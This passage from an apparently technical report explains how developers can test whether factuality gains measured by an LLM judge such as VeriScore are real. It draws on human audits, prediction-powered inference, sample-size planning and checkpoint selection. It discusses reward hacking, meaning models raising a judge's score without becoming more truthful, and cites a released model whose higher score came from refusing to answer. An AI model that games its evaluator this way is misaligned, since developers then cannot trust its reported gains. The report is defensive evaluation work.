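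Both short-answer judges come from OpenAI, so comparing them is a weak test of how much the choice of judge matters. Sun found a much bigger effect with judges from different families. In a test on 100 questions, a small trained add-on scored 1 point above ordinary output with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and 21 points below it with Qwen-235B. Rewording the Llama judge's instructions turned the 1-point gain into a 3-point loss.

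VeriScore isn't fully repeatable either. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same responses, the two lists of claims it extracted were identical for fewer than half of them.

### The audit of 300 claims

Amatya and colleagues also checked VeriScore by hand. Two of them independently labelled the same 300 claims, 50 from each of the five trained models and the untrained one. They saw the prompt, the claim in its context and the retrieved evidence, but not the automatic labels. They could use only that evidence, so the audit tests how well VeriScore compares claims with search results. It can't show when VeriScore accepts a false claim because a web page repeats it, or rejects a true one because the search missed the evidence.

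The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims. VeriScore matched their label on 84% of those claims, which exclude the harder ones where the annotators disagreed. The annotators agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. They also agreed with 99% of the relevance filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The fall of 4 to 15 points in precision is therefore an upper limit.

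In the audit, VeriScore's labels were right for 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. These rates allow a rough estimate of s and f, the shares of true and false claims that a judge accepts. VeriScore accepted about 43 of every 100 claims in the untrained model's biographies. At the audit's rates, annotators would accept 42 of those 43 and 20 of the 57 that VeriScore rejected, or 62 in total. So s is about 68% (42 of 62) and f is about 3% (1 of 38).

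On this estimate, VeriScore accepts few false claims, which makes it a fairly safe judge to train against. Its score could still rise without any increase in the share of true claims if s increased. For example, if that share stayed at 62% after training, but the model wrote true claims that were easier to match with a search result and s rose from 68% to 80%, the judge score would rise by about 7 points.

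Checking whether this happened requires separate error rates for the untrained model and each trained one. The audit sampled 50 claims from each model, but its appendix reports only pooled rates. Separate rates would also have been imprecise. Excluding disagreements and fragments that weren't really claims leaves about 34 claims per model, of which VeriScore had rejected about 14. With so few, the difference between two models' error rates on rejected claims would have a margin of error of about ±35 percentage points. The audit is useful evidence about VeriScore in general, but it doesn't re-validate VeriScore on any of the five trained models.

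### How little the training changed the models

A more basic limitation of the common benchmark as a test of hollow gains is that three of the trained models showed little or no gain on their own methods' rewards. When Amatya and colleagues scored each model's long and short answers with its own method's reward, FLAME's model scored slightly lower than the untrained model, KnowRL's almost the same, and FactAlign's slightly higher. FactGRPO's scored much higher, but only because the other models didn't use the tags that its reward requires.

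Training on the reward also changed the benchmark scores very little, by at most 0.7 points of accuracy on short answers and less than 3 points of precision or F1@K on long ones. Most of the large changes in the tables, including FactGRPO's loss on TruthfulQA and KnowRL's on biographies, were already present after the supervised stage. A model that has barely learned to raise its judge's score has had little opportunity to exploit the judge's errors, so these runs can't show whether the judge-human gap widens under stronger training.

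Some of the methods were also at a disadvantage. FLAME's supervised examples came partly from Llama-2-70B rather than the model being trained, which goes against the method's central idea. KnowRL was designed for reasoning models, and on open-ended prompts Llama never produced the tags used to compute its reward. Using adapters is a smaller concern for KnowRL and FAITH, which originally used LoRA too, than for FactGRPO, which originally trained all the weights. Amatya and colleagues trained each common-benchmark model once, so their significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

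The clearest correction for users of the original methods concerns KnowRL, because Amatya and colleagues tested the released model itself and found that its higher score came from refusing to answer. FLAME's claim to preserve helpfulness is in doubt, although the substituted reward models could explain the result. FactGRPO's published gain of about 20 points on biographies has not been tested at full training length. A full-length rerun that reproduced the gain would not show whether people would confirm it, because the gain would again be measured with VeriScore.

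## How to run a re-validation

A developer who wants people to confirm a gain has to plan for it before training starts, because nobody can generate more responses from a deleted checkpoint or choose the measure of success impartially after seeing the scores.

### Fixing the claim first

A testable claim names the prompts, the measure, the smallest gain worth having and the side effects that would cancel it out. For a model that writes biographies, it might read:

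> On 300 biography prompts kept out of training, the share of claims that annotators find supported by web evidence rises by at least 5 points. Supported claims per response fall by no more than 10%, and refusals rise by no more than 3 points.

A developer who chooses a metric after training can usually find one that improved, because training changes many at once. KnowRL's released model nearly tripled its accuracy on attempted questions while giving fewer right answers. A limit on refusals, set in advance, would have disqualified that gain. A written prediction also helps prevent excuses made after seeing the result. Before evaluating their shortened rerun of FactGRPO, Amatya and colleagues predicted a gain far below the published one because the training was shorter.

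### Keeping the comparison fair

Every checkpoint needs to be tested with the same prompts, decoding settings, length limit, judge and evidence source, because a change in any of them can look like an effect of training. Wang's model gained 15 points when its answers were sampled at random and 2.6 when it gave its most probable answer. FactGRPO's biographies scored higher than the untrained model's when checked against Wikipedia, but not when checked against web search results.

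Search results and commercial judges also change over time, so a score from three months ago is a poor baseline. It is safer to save the responses from every checkpoint and score them all in one session, in mixed order, with stored search results. VeriScore often extracts different claims from the same text on a second run, so the developer should extract the claims once and give the same list to the training judge and the annotators. The held-out judge can score that list too, and then score the responses again with its own extractor and search.

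One response per prompt is enough if there are many prompts. Extra responses about the same person tend to repeat the same facts and mistakes, so they add less information than responses about new people. Tian and colleagues had 59 people in their biography test set, which is probably too few to detect a 5-point change.

### Which outputs to save, and who scores them

The developer should save outputs from the untrained model, from the model after any supervised stage, from several checkpoints during training against the judge, and from the final model. The supervised stage needs its own sample because most of the large changes on Amatya and colleagues' benchmark had already happened by the end of that stage. Intermediate checkpoints show when a problem began. In Su's failed run, nearly all of the rise happened within a few hundred steps, so a developer who saved outputs every 500 steps could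 have missed it. Text takes little storage, and annotators can label it later if the final results look suspicious.

The training judge and the held-out judge score every output, and people label a sample. The training judge's score shows how far the optimisation went. The held-out judge can reveal errors that only the training judge makes, and the human labels can reveal errors that both judges share.

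None of these scores shows whether the model has started to write less or to write about something else. The results for each checkpoint should therefore also include response length, the numbers of extracted and supported claims, the share of claims relevant to the prompt, the refusal rate and the share of responses without any claims. Amatya and colleagues recommend much the same list. A few annotators should also compare whole answers from the old and new models side by side, to catch off-topic answers like the one about Leon Wildes.

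### Labelling the sample

Annotators should receive responses from all the checkpoints in random order, without the model's name or the judge's labels. Someone who knows that the judge accepted a claim may check it less carefully, and the human labels would then repeat the judge's mistakes. Hiding the model's name works less well if training has given the model a recognisable style, such as the headings in Su's run.

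Annotators should also work from the full response, because the extractor can miss claims. Suppose a response makes ten checkable claims, six of them true, and the extractor skips two of the false ones. The judge and the annotators may agree on a score of 6/8, or 75%, although only 60% of the claims are true. If training makes the model phrase more of its false claims in ways that the extractor skips, the judge score and the human score will rise together. Annotators can catch this by marking every checkable claim before they see the extractor's list. The developer can then report what share of the marked claims the extractor found at each checkpoint. In the VeriScore audit, the annotators saw each claim with the sentence it came from and the neighbouring ones, which was enough to check the labels but not to find missing claims.

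Two people should label each claim independently. In the audit, VeriScore matched one annotator on 80% of claims and the other on 75%, but it matched both on 84% of the claims where they agreed with each other. Annotator mistakes probably explain part of that difference. The rest may come from dropping the disputed claims, which are likely to be the hard ones, so it is better to have a third person settle them than to leave them out.

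Annotators also need a label for claims they can't decide. The audit offered "Cannot tell from evidence" for cases where the search results were too vague, contradicted one another or covered only part of the claim. When comparing the labels with VeriScore's, Amatya and colleagues counted these claims as unsupported, as VeriScore does. A re-validation should report the human score twice, once counting undecided claims as unsupported and once leaving them out. If the two scores show different gains, the model has changed how checkable its claims are, and the developer can't tell how much its truthfulness has changed. Annotators should also be able to flag fragments. In the audit, both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items weren't claims.

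Sampling equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims is a good way to study both kinds of judge error, but the results then need reweighting. If the judge accepts a share a of all the claims, and annotators reject a share $e_A$ of the accepted ones and accept a share $e_R$ of the rejected ones, then

$$\text{gap} = a\,e_A - (1-a)\,e_R.$$

In the audit, $e_A$ was about 3% and $e_R$ about 35%. VeriScore accepted 43% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies, which gives a gap of −19 points. If training raised the acceptance rate to 70% and left $e_A$ and $e_R$ unchanged, the gap would shrink to −8 points. But an unweighted half-and-half sample would give −16 both times, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the gap hadn't changed.

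Annotators' error rates can also change as the model is trained, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Evaluators can check for this by changing a name or date in some true claims from each checkpoint and mixing them in with the rest. If annotators miss more of the planted errors in the trained model's text, its human score is probably too high. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so catching them all is only mildly reassuring.

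### Estimating the real gain

The judge has scored everything and people have labelled a sample. The estimate combines the two by taking the judge's gain on all outputs and subtracting the change in the judge-human gap on the labelled ones:

$$\text{estimated gain} = (J_1 - J_0) - (g_1 - g_0),$$

with J and the subscripts as before, and g for the gap on the labelled claims. In the example of a 14-point judge gain, the gap widens from 2 points (62 against 60) to 11 (76 against 65), so the estimated gain is 14 − 9 = 5 points.

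This is an application of prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method that averages a model's predictions over a large dataset and then subtracts their average error, measured on a small labelled one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that with yes-or-no labels the estimate is unbiased at any sample size, however poor the judge, provided the labelled items are a random sample of the same outputs that the judge scored. Labels on outputs from before the training are therefore not reliable evidence about the trained model.

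Unbiased estimates can still be imprecise, and plain PPI can be less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

$$\hat p = h + \lambda\,(J_{\text{unlabelled}} - J_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here h is the human score on the labelled sample, and the bracket corrects for chance in which claims were labelled. If the judge scores the labelled claims lower than the rest, the sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate moves up. The software chooses λ from the data. Plain PPI sets λ to 1, and at 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI does poorly with very few labels and sets a minimum of 15 labelled items, though detecting a 5-point change takes far more.

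Another approach inverts the error-rate formula. If s and f are known, the share of true claims must be

$$p = \frac{J - f}{s - f}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates s and f from human-labelled examples.

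The next table shows each method applied to the same example, in which the true gain is 5 points. The example assumes 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled claims per model, all independent.

| Method | Estimated gain | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores alone | 14 | ±1.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with the untrained model's s and f for both models | 20 | ±2.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate rates for each model | 5 | ±7.1 |
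| Human labels alone | 5 | ±4.2 |
| PPI | 5 | ±4.0 |
| PPI++ | 5 | ±3.5 |

Adding the judge's scores with PPI++ narrows the margin only from 4.2 points to 3.5, and for the trained model on its own, plain PPI is slightly less precise than the human labels alone. Scoring another 100,000 claims with the judge would hardly help, because about 90% of the remaining uncertainty in the PPI estimate comes from the labelled sample. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a similar share in their data when 5% of the responses had reference labels.

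The gap is still worth reporting separately, because PPI++ only estimates how much factuality rose. The change in the gap, here 9 points with a margin of 3.8, shows whether the judge is still as good as it was.

The developer has to average the labels in a way that matches the hypothesis being tested. Claim precision usually means an average over responses, in which a response with five claims counts as much as one with forty. Annotators, however, label individual claims. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses a similar mismatch in search results, where people label documents but the score is for the whole query. For biographies, the developer can have annotators label the same number of randomly chosen claims from each sampled response. The plain average of the labels then estimates the average precision per response. To estimate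 the share of true claims overall, the developer weights each response by its number of claims.

### Why old error rates can't correct a new model

The second row of the table shows what happens when a developer measures s and f carefully before training and reuses them afterwards. With the old s of 0.9 and f of 0.2, the correction turns the trained model's score of 76 into (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7, or 80%, with a narrow margin that makes the result look trustworthy. The true figure is 65%. The correction counts the points gained from extra false acceptances as real and enlarges them, so the error is larger than if the developer had used the raw score.

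The correction can be reused only if s and f are the same for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly reusing it can fail otherwise, even without training against the judge. The paper compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

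| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge scores alone | −4.6 and −3.8 | −12.7 and −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −8.9 and −5.7 | −33.0 and −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 and −0.8 | −0.2 and −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 and −0.8 | +14.9 and +13.7 |

In biology, the shared correction showed a large deficit for the better model, and the 95% intervals excluded zero with both judges. This happened because both judges were far worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The correction divides by s − f, so any mistake in the assumed rates has a larger effect as that difference shrinks.

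Using separate rates removed the confident mistake but made the intervals too wide to use, from about −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large. PPI++ got the direction right but overshot by about the same amount with both judges. This suggests an unlucky split of the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets, although Fiedler doesn't settle the cause. He advises caution with every estimate when s − f is this low.

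The mathematics results show that it is risky to reuse the old error rates just because a test finds no significant change in them. The difference in s − f between the two models wasn't statistically significant for either judge, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead where the models were practically tied. A small shift in the rates can create a false difference of a few points, about the size of many published gains in factuality.

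Landesberg and Narayan propose a safeguard that needs only a small set of new reference labels for each new system. Using one system's outputs, they fit a rule that converts judge scores into predicted quality. They then use the new labels to test whether the rule's average error is still zero on each new system. If it isn't, they refit the rule or refuse to report a quality figure. The rule passed for three systems similar to the original and failed for one instructed to be unhelpful, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31. The reference labels came from GPT-5 instead of people, and a deliberately unhelpful system is easy to catch. Detecting a model that has drifted slightly towards a judge's weaknesses would require a much larger sample.

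### How many claims to label, and at what cost

For each labelled claim, the judge's label minus the human one is +1, 0 or −1. If the two disagree on a share d of the claims and the average difference is b, the variance is d − b². To detect a change δ in the gap between two checkpoints, with 80% power at the 5% level, each checkpoint needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - b^2)}{\delta^2}$$

independent claims. The VeriScore audit suggests a d of 16%. With no net bias, a 5-point change needs about 1,000 claims per checkpoint and a 10-point change about 250.

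The 16% disagreement rate is only a starting point, because the audit sample was balanced and left out disputed claims. Reweighting the audit's rates to match the untrained model's biographies raises disagreement to 21%, with a net bias of −19 points, and increases the required sample size to about 1,100. If each claim gets only one label, and those labels are as noisy as the second annotator's, the required size could reach 1,560. An exploited judge will disagree with people more often than it did before training, so the planning figure should err on the high side.

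Claims from the same response also aren't independent. A model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong, and one misleading web page can lead the judge to mislabel several claims. If annotators label m claims per response and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the required number of claims grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 claims per response and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. A small pilot can measure the correlation so that it doesn't have to be assumed.

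At FActScore's annotation cost of about $4 per biography, the totals are as follows.

| Change in the gap to detect | Independent claims per checkpoint | Claims after clustering | Responses | Cost per checkpoint | Two checkpoints, double labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 250 | 730 | 37 | $150 | $590 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 2,900 | 146 | $580 | $2,300 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 8,100 | 405 | $1,600 | $6,500 |

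That price dates from 2023. Long answers that require open web searches will cost more, and medical answers may need specialists. Even at several times the price, a check for a 5-point change costs much less than a training run like Chen and colleagues'.

Labelling fewer claims per response, but from more responses, saves money. With five claims per response the factor falls to 1.4, so 1,400 claims from 281 responses give the same precision as 2,900 claims from 146. But the annotators must read nearly twice as many responses. A reasonable compromise is to mark every claim in 30 or 40 responses per checkpoint, to see what the extractor misses, and to label a few claims from each of the others.

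Using the same prompts at both checkpoints can also reduce the sample needed. If the judge tends to misjudge the same obscure people both times, those errors partly cancel when the developer subtracts one gap from the other. To benefit from this, the developer has to calculate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts, keeping the two responses to each prompt together. Resampling single claims would ignore the clustering of claims within prompts and make the margin too narrow.

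A sample large enough to detect a change in the gap may still be too small to measure the gain. In the 14-point example, 1,000 labelled claims from only 50 responses would give an estimated change in the gap of 9 points with a margin of about 6.4, so the developer would know that the judge had become more lenient. The estimated gain from plain PPI would be 5 points with a margin of 6.8, which is too wide to show whether factuality rose at all.

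A non-significant change does not show that the gap stayed the same. To claim that the gap moved by less than 5 points, a developer needs the whole 95% confidence interval for the change to lie between −5 and +5. With 1,000 independent claims per checkpoint and 16% disagreement, the margin of error is 3.5 points, so the observed change has to be under 1.5 points in either direction.

### Watching the run and deciding when to stop

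The held-out judge can score every saved checkpoint during training. If its score flattens while the training judge's keeps rising, the developer has a reason to send responses to annotators early. When the reward uses a rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate and self-internalization gap can also serve as warning signs. None of these measures alone should settle whether the training judge is still reliable, since a held-out judge may share the training judge's weakness.

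Human checks during training can be small if the baseline sample is large. Once annotators have labelled 146 responses from the untrained model, labelling 21 from a later checkpoint is enough to detect a 10-point change in the gap and costs about $84. But repeated tests raise the risk of a false alarm, and five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 23% chance of at least one. Testing each checkpoint at the 1% level reduces that chance to about 5% but requires 34 responses per checkpoint.

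The developer should write down the stopping rule before the run. For example, the rule could be to pause when the gap has widened significantly, or when two successive human samples show no further gain while the judge score is still rising. After a pause, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a better judge if the annotators found judge errors, or with a revised reward if they found a missing criterion.

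A developer who uses the human labels to choose the best checkpoint needs new labels, on new prompts, for the final report, because the chosen checkpoint's score on the original sample is partly due to luck.

### How a held-out judge stops being held out

When a developer uses a held-out judge to choose a checkpoint, that judge's score for the chosen checkpoint will tend to be too high. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally factual, and the judge's score for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. If the developer picks that checkpoint and reports the same score, the report will show a gain of about 3 points that doesn't exist.

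Lumer and colleagues saw a larger version of this when they optimised a research agent's prompts. They chose the best of seven candidates on 24 validation tasks, where it earned a reward of 0.874, against 0.672 for the original prompts. That gain of 0.202 fell to 0.079 on 500 new tasks scored by the same judges. The optimiser had copied answers into the prompts, but these earned no extra reward even on the questions they came from, so Lumer and colleagues attribute the drop to choosing the prompts on a small sample with a noisy judge.

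New prompts remove the luck, as the 500 tasks did, but not the judge's biases. If the held-out judge tends to accept confident but unsupported claims, choosing checkpoints by its score favours models that make such claims, and the same judge will overrate those models on any set of prompts. A developer who uses one judge to choose checkpoints should report scores from another that had no role in the choice.

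Adjusting a judge's instructions until it matches the human labels also means those labels can no longer serve as an independent test of the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. Wahi tuned it on 15 directories until it gave the same score as human reviewers on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, agreement was 51.9%.

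Those percentages correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the judge still matched the 12 when it scored the full set, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting to the 15, which is the obvious explanation, but people had scored only 15 of the 54 directories. The reference scores for the rest came from a language model that he had tuned to resemble the reviewers, so some of the drop may reflect that model's mistakes. Fifteen directories is also a very small sample. Even without any tuning, a judge that matches on 12 of 15 could have a true agreement rate anywhere from 52% to 96%. The case therefore can't show how much tuning inflates agreement, but it does show why a developer shouldn't quote the agreement rate from the examples used for tuning.

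Wahi's later practice is a good model for keeping a test set clean. He splits the cases once, before the optimisation, and never changes the split. The optimiser sees only training cases, and the program that runs it takes only the overall pass rate from the test cases. This limits what can leak, though a developer who keeps the version with the best test score is still selecting on it. The size of the test set also matters. Most of Wahi's had four to eight cases, so one case was worth 12 to 25 points. With the largest, scores rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 test cases. Wahi considers this his one defensible claim of generalisation, but the test gain amounts to only two cases.

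### What each pattern of results allows a developer to claim

In every row of the table, the training judge's score has risen. The held-out judge's gain is "as expected" if the ratio of its gain to the training judge's gain fits the ratio of their s − f values on the untrained model's text. "Other measures" are detail, relevance, length and refusals.

| Held-out judge's gain | Human-measured gain | Other measures | Justified claim |
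|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | At least the minimum set in advance, with the gap steady | Steady | Factuality rose on this kind of prompt, by the human figure |
| Smaller than expected | Clearly above zero, with a wider gap | Steady | Part of the gain is real; the PPI++ estimate and its margin show how much |
| Near zero | Near zero, with a narrow margin | Steady | Factuality didn't rise noticeably, and changes in the judge's error rates explain the higher score |
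| As expected | Near zero, with a narrow margin | Steady | No gain in factuality; the judges probably share a weakness, unless annotators have begun to miss real improvements |
| As expected | Larger than the training judge's | Steady | Factuality rose, and the training judge understated the gain |
| As expected | Similar to the training judge's | Fewer supported claims or more refusals | The model makes fewer false claims but also gives less information |
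| As expected | Similar to the training judge's | Less relevant or vaguer answers | More of the claims are true, but the answers may be worse, and a better judge won't fix the reward |
| Any | Margin wide enough to include both zero and the training judge's gain | Any | Nothing yet about factuality; the sample is too small |
| As expected | Not measured | Any | A second judge agrees that the score rose, but the size of any gain in factuality is unknown |
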